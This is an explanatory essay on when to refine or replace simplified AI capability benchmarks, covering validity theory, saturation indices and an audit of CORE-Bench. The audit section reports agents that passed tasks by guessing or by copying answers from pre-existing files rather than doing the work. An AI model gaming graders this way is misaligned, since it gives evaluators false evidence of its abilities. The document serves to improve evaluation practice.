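# When to replace a simplified AI capability evaluation rather than refine it

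## Simplified capability evaluations and the ways to change them

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, check the results and report a score. A benchmark is an evaluation whose tasks and scoring stay fixed so that many systems can take the same test. Most benchmarks are far simpler than the work they are meant to represent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

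Simplicity can be an advantage in a capability evaluation, because a short test with clear answers costs little and anyone can repeat it. Problems begin when systems become too capable for the test to measure, or when someone uses the score to settle a question the test wasn't designed to answer. Evaluators then have to decide whether to keep the test as it is, refine it or replace it.

### From problem statement to pass or fail

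Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for software teams, gives an invented but typical example of an evaluation task. An agent, meaning a language model that can take actions such as editing files, has to fix a security hole that opens in a login system when the password field is empty. The task consists of a description of the problem, the system's code and the conditions for success.

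A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold), gives it the problem statement, runs its commands, returns the results and stops it when it reaches a limit on time or text. Inside the harness, the agent opens the login code, changes it, runs some tests, perhaps changes it again, and finishes. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the choice of harness can matter a great deal. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4, at a medium reasoning setting, on CORE-Bench v1.1, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published results from a paper's code. The model solved 95% of the tasks in one harness and 51% in another.

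The next part is the grader, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. In the login example, the main graders are two small test programs, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. Each checks that the system refuses entry. The agent passes if both checks succeed and fails otherwise. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from reported bugs in open-source Python projects, similarly requires the agent's change to make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. The score is usually the share of tasks passed.

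### The simplifications and the reasons for them

An engineer at a company who received the same bug report would work under different conditions. For one thing, the report might be vague or wrong, and the engineer would have to find out what the problem was. The test problem is self-contained because a vague one makes the grading unfair. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Its example of what happens otherwise comes from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one location, so an agent can do the job properly and still fail.

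The engineer could also ask a colleague whether the system should just refuse a blank password or lock the account too, but the agent has nobody to ask. Having a person on call to answer questions would be expensive, and that person would probably give different agents different help, so the agents would no longer be taking the same test. When the evaluation tests conversation skills, as in customer service, evaluators often have a second model play the customer.

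In the company, a reviewer would read the change before accepting it. Evaluators prefer to grade with a program because it is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it is identical to the stored one, while 13.0% used human ratings. A program can reject a good solution that its author did not foresee. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that evaluators who need a mechanical verdict also end up choosing cut-and-dried tasks, which leaves out the messier parts of real work. Naam is a commentator who argues against forecasts of fast AI progress, but this point does not depend on those forecasts.

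An engineer whose first fix fails can try again the next day with the reviewer's comments, but evaluators typically count each attempt separately and report the chance of success on the first try, a measure called pass@1. They run several attempts only to get a steadier average, since a model's output varies from run to run. This is reasonable for coding, because users mostly want a fix that works the first time. Other scoring rules give very different numbers. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The second figure is the relevant one for a customer who needs the agent to work every time.

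Last, the test has a fixed budget of time, text or money. Without one, a comparison of two systems would partly measure how much the evaluators spent on each. The size of the budget still affects the result. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from nine evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at a low effort setting and 58 at the maximum. The maximum setting cost about ten times as much per task.

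### Idealisation and abstraction

Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of simplification, abstraction and idealisation. *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) defines abstraction as leaving things out while still giving a literally true description, and idealisation as treating a thing as having features that it clearly lacks. In its examples from the mathematics of evolution, a biologist abstracts by describing a population only by how common the variants of one gene are, and idealises by assuming that the population is infinitely large.

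The login task contains both an abstraction and an idealisation. The record "passed" is an abstraction because it is true but omits how many files the agent opened and how readable its code is. Evaluators idealise when they treat passing the two test programs as a complete repair of the hole, since a change could pass both and still leave another way in or lock out legitimate users.

Evaluators can often recover what an abstraction omits from the transcript, the stored record of everything the agent did, for example by going back and counting the files. An idealisation is harder to undo after the fact. A transcript can't show what the agent would have done with a colleague to consult, so evaluators have to run a different test to find out.

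The line between the two is not always clear. Godfrey-Smith notes that it is hard simply to omit a factor such as friction from an equation; one usually has to imagine it absent. Evaluations have the same difficulty, perhaps in a stronger form, because someone has to run them. A written description of programming need not mention colleagues, but a test environment either includes someone to ask or does not. Sánchez-Dorado (2025) adds in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* that the parts of a system depend on one another, so omitting one can distort the rest, and whether an omission is harmless depends on the model's purpose. This is a fair objection to sorting simplifications once and for all, but the distinction remains usable for a given test and purpose.

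### Construct validity, saturation and contamination

Nobody can measure "coding ability" directly, the way one measures height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a construct, a term from social science. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues give a simple example of weak construct validity. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse problems from an exam that forbids calculators, and the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on those problems would not predict how well a model calculates with large numbers.

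A saturated benchmark can no longer tell the best systems apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are bunched together at a lower level, the paper calls this stagnation. CORE-Bench v1.1 is an example of saturation. It has 39 tasks, so scores of 97.4% and 94.9% differ by a single task, and the margins of error that Nadgir and colleagues report for the two scores overlap almost entirely.

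Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than the skill evaluators wanted to measure. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping problems or answers private, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on such evaluations.

### Keep, refine, replace, or run a second test

An evaluator who doubts a test has four options. The first is to keep it. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index but retained Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the best model scored 67%, well short of the ceiling. Even a saturated test can be worth keeping for another purpose. Anthropic describes moving such tests into a regression suite, a set of tasks that the system should nearly always pass, so that developers can tell from a falling score that something has broken.

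Refining a test means correcting or extending parts of it while keeping the task format, the unit of scoring and the scale. Artificial Analysis refined AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and of how often models make up answers, by removing questions that were public or had become too easy, revising ambiguous or wrong ones, and adding new ones. Models scored on average 2 points lower on the new version, with a median difference of 0.6, so old and new results remain roughly comparable.

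Replacing a test means building one with a different task format, unit of scoring or setting, so that the old and new scores are not directly comparable. Qodo, which makes code-review software, used to test models on coding problems they had to answer in one go. According to Anthropic, Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because these problems did not measure the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built a new evaluation in which an agent works through many steps. Changing the grader can also make scores incomparable. In FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the company Cognition, an attempt succeeds if the maintainer of the software project would accept the change. That success rate cannot be calculated from the share of changes that pass their tests.

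The fourth option is to keep the simple test and run a richer one beside it. Nadgir and colleagues continued to use CORE-Bench and added a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced the results of 20 papers, with or without an agent's help. Help from an agent cut the time by about half. The true saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit before the work was finished. CORE-Bench could not have measured this saving, because it tests agents working alone.

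METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, did something similar for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). METR included tasks that call for judgement as well as tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful.

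The name of a test is a poor guide to whether it refines or replaces an earlier one. Artificial Analysis describes HLE-Diamond both as a "refined" version of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, and as "replacing" it. The task is still to answer a question, and the score is still the share of right answers. By the definitions above, this is a refinement as long as the scale is also the same, meaning that the same models score about the same on both versions. If they do not, a graph that joins the old percentages to the new ones will show a jump caused by the change of test.

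CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions, is a harder case because Artificial Analysis made two changes to it. It dropped 30 of the 70 questions, which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and it let the models run code. The first change stretches the scale, but arithmetic can undo it. If a model solves a share *h* of the 40 remaining questions, and would also solve all 30 dropped ones, its score on the full set is (30 + 40*h*)/70. GPT-6 Astra's 72% becomes 84%, and the 45% of a weaker model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, becomes 69%, so the gap between them shrinks from 27 points to about 15. The code tool changes the setting, much as a calculator changes an arithmetic exam, and the only way to learn its effect is to run the same models with and without it. The new CritPt is a replacement, even though it keeps the old name and many of the old questions.

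### Why the choice now comes up so often

Benchmarks quickly become too easy. According to Anthropic, the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. Nadgir and colleagues observe that the common response is to replace a saturated test with a harder one. Artificial Analysis launched version 4 of its index in January 2026 and version 5 in October, with five of the nine components new or revised. Its guide to methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists as "legacy" the original Humanity's Last Exam and AIME 2025, a set of problems from a 2025 school mathematics competition.

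Benchmark scores now also guide decisions about deploying models and inform policy and regulation, as Akhtar and colleagues note. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on METR's investigation of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models have climbed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools the results of many benchmarks, about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Naam, using OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI, argues that forecasts built on the same index greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can complete. The two claims are compatible, since a system can improve quickly and still fall short on messy work. But a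 regulator or company board would want to know which claim a benchmark score supports, and most of the underlying tests exist to rank models.

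## Deciding whether an evaluation fits its new purpose

An evaluator who doubts a test should first check whether it is unfit for its new use. A crude test may be good enough, and a realistic one may not help. People who build computer models of floods or the climate face the same problem, as do people who write school examinations. Philosophers of science and testing specialists have each developed a way to deal with it.

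### Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists should ask whether a model, such as a climate simulation or a strain of mice that stands in for human patients, is adequate for a particular purpose. They could instead judge it by how accurately and completely it represents its target, the part of the world it stands for, but then the ideal would be a perfect copy. Parker intends her definitions to cover other tools as well, so they extend to AI evaluations, where the target is the work that an AI system might do.

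Parker uses "purpose" to mean a goal, such as predicting, explaining or teaching something. This goal often serves a practical one. In one of her examples, planners who want to protect the Rhine delta in the Netherlands from floods use a model to predict the rough effects of each water policy.

Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability in a type of use. Her example of reliability is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. The model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their usual method in their usual circumstances, are very likely to predict correctly whether the water will pass a hazardous level in the next 48 hours. A change in the user, method, circumstances, target or goal may change whether the model is adequate.

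This is why likeness to the target is not enough. Equations can be very accurate but too complex for the user to see the explanation in them. The Rhine planners needed a model that ran fast enough to compare many policies. A model with large errors can still work well if the errors cancel out, so an evaluator can't always judge its parts one at a time. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that climate scientists judged the same models differently for different purposes, giving some less weight or none in estimates of future warming but not in estimates of some other variables.

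On this view, an excellent simulation can be inadequate when a careless user gets a bad result from it. One might object that this blames the model for the user's failings, but Parker replies that the model is inadequate only for that use, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method. Similarly, if a company mistakes an AI evaluation's ranking for a forecast of its savings, it may need a better explanation of the score rather than a new test.

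She also suggests looking for an easier purpose when nobody can tell whether a model serves the harder one. Scientists may be unable to show that a climate model predicts warming to within a stated margin, but they can still use it to find out what is possible. Similarly, a coding benchmark can show that a system can repair a certain kind of bug, even if it is a poor guide to how often the system would do so in a company.

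### Kane's chain from score to decision

Parker does not specify how an evaluator should combine the evidence into a verdict. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, offers a procedure in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990). He treats validity as a property of an interpretation or use of the scores, not of the test itself. The evaluator first writes down what Kane calls the interpretive argument, which is the reasoning, including its assumptions, that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision. The evaluator then builds the validity argument by collecting evidence for and against each step.

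His example is an algebra test that a college uses to place students in either calculus or remedial algebra. The reasoning has three main assumptions: students need algebra to succeed in calculus, the test measures the algebra they need, and the pass mark is in the right place. Other assumptions are easy to overlook, such as that the remedial course actually teaches algebra. If it doesn't, the college gains little from the test, however accurate the scores are.

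Kane notes that the argument is no stronger than its weakest links, so the evaluator should examine the most doubtful assumptions first. The pass mark deserves more attention than the assumption that calculus requires algebra, which nobody seriously doubts and which further evidence would do little to strengthen. If a check fails, the evaluator can abandon the project, make large or small changes to the test or the interpretation, or claim less. For example, if the college also used the algebra test to place students in science courses and found that the scores did not predict how they did there, it could stop using the test for science and keep it for mathematics.

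*The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) explains that Kane typically divides the chain into four inferences. For a coding benchmark, scoring is the step from what the system did to a record of passes and failures. Generalisation goes from these tasks to others of the same kind, and extrapolation goes to different work outside the test. Utilisation is the step to a decision. Kane means the four as examples, not a checklist.

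Some critics find the approach too flexible to be practical. Raymond and her colleagues also observe that few researchers in their field, the training of health professionals, write the first argument out properly. Those who don't may collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. This hardly counts against Kane's approach, since he wrote partly to correct that habit.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts the approach to machine learning as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that the measurement *M* supports the inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. Three assumptions are sufficient to infer how a system would do on further tasks of the same kind: the test tasks are independent of the system (for instance, it has not trained on them), they are independent samples from one source, and there are enough of them. Broader conclusions need further assumptions.

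### One score used for ranking and for trends

A hypothetical benchmark contains 200 bugs from open-source projects for AI systems to repair. A program grades each repair, and every system gets one attempt per bug in the same harness with the same budget. System A repairs 120 of the bugs and scores 60%.

A software team wants to rank system A, which scored 60%, against system B, which scored 55%. The team has to infer whether A would also do better on other bugs of this kind, and avoid choosing the worse system because of luck or an unfair setup. With 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly 10 points if the team treats the two scores as independent. Because both systems took the same test, the team can compare them more precisely by looking only at the tasks that just one of them solved. If A alone solved 12 and B alone solved 2, two equally good systems would differ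 by at least that much only about 1% of the time. If A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 20, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, even though each system's overall score is the same in both cases.

The artificiality of the tasks matters little to this team as long as it affects both systems equally. The shared harness is a more serious problem because it may suit one system better than the other. The team can check for this by running each system in the harness its developer recommends.

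A researcher tracking a trend might compare A's 60% with the 40% that the best system scored a year earlier, and infer that systems have become better at repairing software. That inference would be wrong if the higher score reflected some other change. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar use of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers treated as a measure of progress in image classification generally. That use requires evidence that gains on ImageNet carry over to other sets of images, and that the benchmark captures what people mean by image classification.

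For the trend, the main concern is that the set of tasks is fixed. Bean and colleagues point out that developers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark end up with techniques specific to it, even if they act in good faith. But changing the tasks or how they are graded can make new scores incomparable with old ones. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects correct repairs on 20 of the 200 tasks. Fixing the grader could raise A's score by up to 10 points with no change in A. The team that wants a ranking would welcome the fix, but the researcher would have to rerun the older systems before using the new scores.

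### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Now suppose a government agency wants to know whether A could break into a company's network without human help. The agency hopes to conclude that A cannot, and the worst error would be to declare A safe when it isn't.

A system that scores 60% on repairing bugs that somebody has already found and described may or may not be able to carry out a break-in, which is much harder. Its score therefore cannot show that it is dangerous, only that the agency needs a harder test.

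Failing an easy test can be more informative. If A had repaired almost none of the bugs, the agency could have argued that any system able to break into a network could also make simple repairs, that A can't make simple repairs, and that A therefore can't break in. The argument is valid, but the agency would have needed evidence for both premises.

The first premise is that the real task is at least as hard as the test for an AI system working under an attacker's conditions. The agency can't take this for granted, because an attacker needs to find only one way in and might download a ready-made tool to do it. Some simplifications, such as a clear description of the problem, make the test easier than the real task. Others, such as a ban on internet access, make it harder and so weaken the agency's argument.

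The second premise is that A was unable to make the repairs, not just that it failed to make them this time. To support it, the agency has to test A at full strength, with a good harness, a generous budget and many attempts, and make sure that A was not refusing. Allowing only one attempt per task does little harm in a ranking but is a serious problem for this premise. A system with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will usually fail if it gets only one, but has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation by Phuong and others in which repeated trials similarly showed that the systems could do the tasks but were unlikely to.

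Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a comparable problem in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model predicted poorly. Some wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle, but concluding this requires ruling out other explanations, such as too small a sample or missing information about the families. Similarly, an agency that sees only failures has to rule out a weak harness and a small budget before concluding that an AI model lacks a capability.

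If a test is harder than the real task, a pass would be evidence that the model is dangerous, but a failure would not show whether it is.

### Predicting usefulness at work

A company considering a product built on A needs the longest chain of inferences of the four. From A's repairs in the benchmark, it has to infer how well the product will repair the company's own bugs, then what the software will be like after engineers have reviewed the changes, and finally how much time or money the product will save. The worse error would usually be to expect too much. The main threats to these inferences are the benchmark's self-contained tasks and automatic grader, because a change can pass its tests and still be one no engineer would accept.

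To judge whether the product will save time, a company needs to know its own acceptance rate and reviewing time, and the benchmark measures neither. Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to fix a bug by hand and 15 minutes to review the product's attempt, and always notices a bad attempt and then fixes the bug by hand. If 60% of the attempts are acceptable, the average time per bug is 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes, a saving of 21. If only 20% are acceptable on the company's own code, the average is 63 minutes and the product wastes time. The company breaks even at 25%.

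A second study, such as a trial at another firm in which engineers worked faster with an AI product, does not automatically fill the gap. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported steps make a well-supported chain only if the conclusion of the first supplies the premise of the second. The system, the population of tasks, the conditions, the outcome and the period must match, or someone must show that the differences don't matter. A benchmark result for A alone and a trial of a finished product that other people built on a different model may both be correct and have no bearing on each other.

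Reynolds gives a real example from legal research. Vendors of tools that look up sources advertised them as free of invented answers, based on how the tools were built. When researchers tested the tools, they found invented material in answers to more than 17% of queries.

If the company runs a good trial on its own bugs, it may not need the benchmark. In Reynolds's terms, the trial can bypass the benchmark instead of extending it. The benchmark could still help the company decide which products to try.

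### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

The review by Bean and colleagues gives the best available picture of how often benchmark makers supply the evidence that such arguments need. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for three of the conferences). A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of those and answered a fixed set of questions about each one, covering the ability that the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

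Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the papers had a contested definition or none. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the tasks were chosen only because the material was easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% this was part of the reason. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare systems. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

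*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it cites these results and concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. A benchmark whose makers gave no evidence of validity may still be valid for some uses, and the software team above could choose between A and B without an agreed definition of coding ability. The review's own conclusions are milder. For example, it finds that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics but doubtful as a measure of logical reasoning.

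Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for evaluation makers. They advise them to define the ability being tested, measure it without unrelated demands such as a difficult answer format, and choose representative tasks. Makers who reuse old material should state its limitations. They should also check for contamination, use proper statistics, analyse the errors and justify the claim of validity.

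The error analysis is especially useful for deciding whether to change a test. If systems fail because they lack the ability in question, the test is working as intended, but if they fail because of the answer format, the evaluator has a specific fault to repair. The review also recommends reporting results on both versions when adapting an older benchmark.

The sample leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, as well as everything since 2024. The reviewers also judged benchmarks mainly against their makers' claims, so a benchmark could satisfy all eight recommendations and still be wrong for a use its makers never considered.

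### When the purpose is vague or changes

One possible objection to both Parker and Kane is that a benchmark may have no definite purpose to be adequate for. Its makers often have none in mind, or they have one and other people then use the scores for something else.

Vague purposes are the easier half of the problem. Parker accepts that people often state purposes ambiguously, and says the evaluator must then decide what would count as success before judging the model. "Tracking progress", for example, could mean tracking the best score at any price or the best score on a fixed budget, and the two can rise at different rates. Calling a benchmark "general purpose" doesn't help. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms from several disciplines, reports the argument that this label is "dangerous and deceptive", partly because it encourages misuse.

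Kane concedes that validating a test is harder when its interpretation keeps changing. But the evaluator rarely has to start again, because some parts of the argument support others. If the algebra test turned out to measure reading skill, every use of it would suffer. If it measured algebra well but did not predict success in calculus, perhaps because the calculus teacher covers the algebra in class, the college could still use it to measure algebra. Similarly, when a coding benchmark used to rank models is reused to rule out danger, evidence that its grader is accurate still applies, but the evaluator has to compare the test with the real task again. Scientific data are also often repurposed, and *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) extends the same standard to them.

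Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, extends the objection with an example from research on microbes. She argues that when the people who produce data are separate from those who use it, adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluation. AI benchmarks are often in this position. Their makers can't foresee every use, and their users may not know how the tasks were chosen.

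Reynolds's partial answer is that makers should report results in enough detail for later uses, and users should supply the evidence about their own setting. An average often doesn't give enough detail. One system might score 60% by solving every small repair and no large ones, and another by solving 60% of each. A company with mostly large repairs would want to know which it was buying. This answer fails when the makers of a private benchmark publish only a single percentage, because the user may then have no way of telling whether the score fits the new purpose.

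### Questions to answer in writing

An evaluator should be able to answer the following questions before changing the evaluation. Written answers are better than a discussion because colleagues can check them, and anyone who later uses the score for another purpose can see what has changed.

1. Who will use the score, for what decision, and what would they do differently if it were 40% instead of 60%?
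2. What exactly has to be true for that decision to be right? Would a weaker claim be enough?
3. What are the steps from the score to that claim, and which of them is the most doubtful?
4. Is it worse to overestimate the system or to underestimate it? Which simplifications push the score up, and which push it down?
5. Do the system, harness, budget and number of attempts in the test match those in the real use? If the aim is to rule something out, has anyone tested the system at full strength?
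6. How large a difference in scores would matter, and does the test have enough tasks to detect it?
7. Could existing transcripts, results for individual tasks or a small trial settle the most doubtful step without a new test?
8. Who else relies on the present version, and what would they lose if it changed?

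## Finding the fault in the tasks, the grader or the harness

An evaluator may know what conclusion a score has to support and still not know why the score no longer supports it. If every good system scores 95%, the test may be too easy, or the systems may be able to open a file that contains the answers. If they all stop at 75%, the test may be hard, or a quarter of its tasks may be impossible. These faults have different remedies, most of which take much less work than building a new evaluation, so the evaluator should diagnose the fault first.

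### Measuring how closely the top scores bunch together

Akhtar and colleagues devised a saturation index that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard. It needs only the number of tasks, *n*, and the scores of the best and fifth-best models, *s*₁ and *s*₅, written as fractions. The calculation starts with the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone would often produce:

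*E* = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

Dividing the actual gap by this gives *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/*E*, and the index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two models score the same, about 0.37 when their scores differ by one standard error, and about 0.02 when they differ by two. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high.

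In one of their examples, MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The sum in square brackets is 0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.0256. Dividing this by √500 (22.4) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.034. The gap of 0.010 between the two scores is only 0.30 standard errors, so the index is exp(−0.30²), or 0.92.

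A standard error is normally calculated from the number of tasks, but this formula uses the square root of that number, so the index in effect treats 500 problems as if there were only 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with the usual formula the largest would hardly ever have counted as saturated. Their choice is a judgement rather than a statistical result, and it affects how benchmarks are classified. With the usual formula, MATH-500 would have an index of about 0.14, which counts as low saturation, although the gap between its top models would still be too small to pass an ordinary significance test. When the researchers tried the usual formula on all their benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out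 of five.

The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding what to do with one of them. For that decision, a task-by-task comparison of two systems is more precise.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, many taken from the reports that large AI developers publish with their models. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, origin and known defects. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60, and 0.9 or higher for 14 of those.

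Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Age is a plausible cause because developers have had longer to tune their systems to older tests, but the study can't separate this from other explanations. Part of the effect of size comes from how the index is calculated, since more tasks mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

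The researchers found no sign that hiding the test data delays saturation. However, they compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, so they could have missed even a large benefit. Even if hiding the data stops a model from memorising the answers, the model can still become good at the task.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, but this result is tentative because the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

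### When the scores bunch below the ceiling

The index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models have similar but lower scores. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has a higher index (0.99) than MATH-500, although the best models scored only about 79% on LiveBench. Some of the 29 benchmarks that count as saturated may therefore have stagnated instead.

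If a valid test is saturated, the models have learned to do the task, which Akhtar and colleagues stress can be good news. Stagnation is harder to interpret. The models may share a weakness, and then waiting can be enough. Some stagnated benchmarks have begun to separate models again after a new kind of model arrived. The test may also be too noisy to detect real differences.

Another possible cause is a grader that rejects correct work, which OpenAI found in its audits of SWE-bench Verified. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass. A perfect system would score 80%, so systems at 76% and 78% would be close to the ceiling. One quick check is to list the tasks that none of the top systems solved. If the systems mostly fail on the same tasks, someone who knows the subject should try those tasks by hand. If each system fails on different tasks, broken tasks are a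 less likely explanation.

### How researchers found the faults in CORE-Bench

An evaluator can rarely find the fault from scores alone, and so also has to read what the systems did. Nadgir and colleagues did this for CORE-Bench Hard, the hardest level of the original CORE-Bench. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent gets the code and data of a published paper in computer science, medicine or the social sciences, and the instructions file that came with the code. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as which group in a medical study had the highest median on some measure.

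Early agents often failed because they couldn't resolve conflicts between software versions. Later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, that scored close to the maximum after he corrected a few grading errors by hand. This result raised the questions of what else was wrong with the grading and whether the agents were really reproducing the papers.

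Nadgir and colleagues analyzed the agents' transcripts, or logs, using Docent, a tool in which a language model reads each log and flags whatever matches a written description. For answers marked wrong, the model looked for agents that had done the task and given a defensible answer. For answers marked right, it looked for agents that had not run the paper's code properly or had not calculated the answer. It also checked every log for answers that the agent could have read from a file that was there from the start. The researchers then reviewed themselves all the tasks marked wrong and all those the model had flagged.

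They used the logs to decide what to do with each task:

- If the agent's work was sound but the grader had marked it wrong, they corrected the question, the stored answer or the grading program.
- If the grader had marked the answer right but the agent had guessed it or copied it from an existing file, they removed the task.
- If the agent had run only the part of the code it needed and got the right answer honestly, they left the task alone.
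- If the agent had made a real mistake, they also left the task alone, because the test was working.

Fifteen tasks had errors. In one, the stored answer was the lowest value on a chart's axis instead of the highest. Three had unclear or mistaken questions, and four were unsolvable, for example because a dataset was no longer online. In the other seven, the grading was too strict. For example, an agent might report the unrounded accuracy from a text file when the stored answer was the rounded figure from a chart.

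Twenty tasks allowed shortcuts, including four of the 15 with errors. One task was to identify the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. Another required a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a data file, without running the paper's code.

Of the 45 tasks, 31 had at least one fault. The errors tend to lower the score and the shortcuts tend to raise it, so they can partly cancel out in the total. Most of these faults were very hard to find earlier, because an agent that can't install the software never gets far enough to take a shortcut or have a right answer marked wrong. The researchers found one fault only because several agents failed a task without making any visible mistake. They had run that paper's code three times when they wrote the task and got the same answer each time, but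 when they ran it twice more, they found that the answer varied.

CORE-Bench v1.1 removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 new ones of the same kind, for a total of 39. The top score is 100% and the fifth-best is 97.4%, which gives a saturation index of about 0.85, so the benchmark is still saturated after the corrections. They were still worth making, because nobody could previously be sure that a high score meant an agent had reproduced the papers, and that conclusion is now much safer.

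Log analysis can miss faults because it finds only what the evaluator thinks to look for. Nadgir and colleagues did not read every successful run by hand, so any shortcut the model failed to flag would still be in the benchmark. They say they will keep correcting it as new faults appear.

### Checking the result on other fields

High scores on a repaired benchmark may still reflect tuning to its tasks. Developers who work on the same tasks for a long time adjust their prompts, tools and time limits to fix whatever went wrong, and some of those adjustments may not help on other tasks. Nadgir and colleagues therefore built a second set, CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), with ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The 12 agents they tested on it scored between 84.2% and 100%.

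They conclude that accuracy is saturated on this set as well, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the set has only 19 tasks. Their criterion is that the best and fifth-best agents differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, calculated with the square root of the number of tasks, so a gap of almost 29 points would have met it. The actual gap was 10.5 points, or two tasks, and the saturation index is about 0.60, which Akhtar and colleagues would call moderate.

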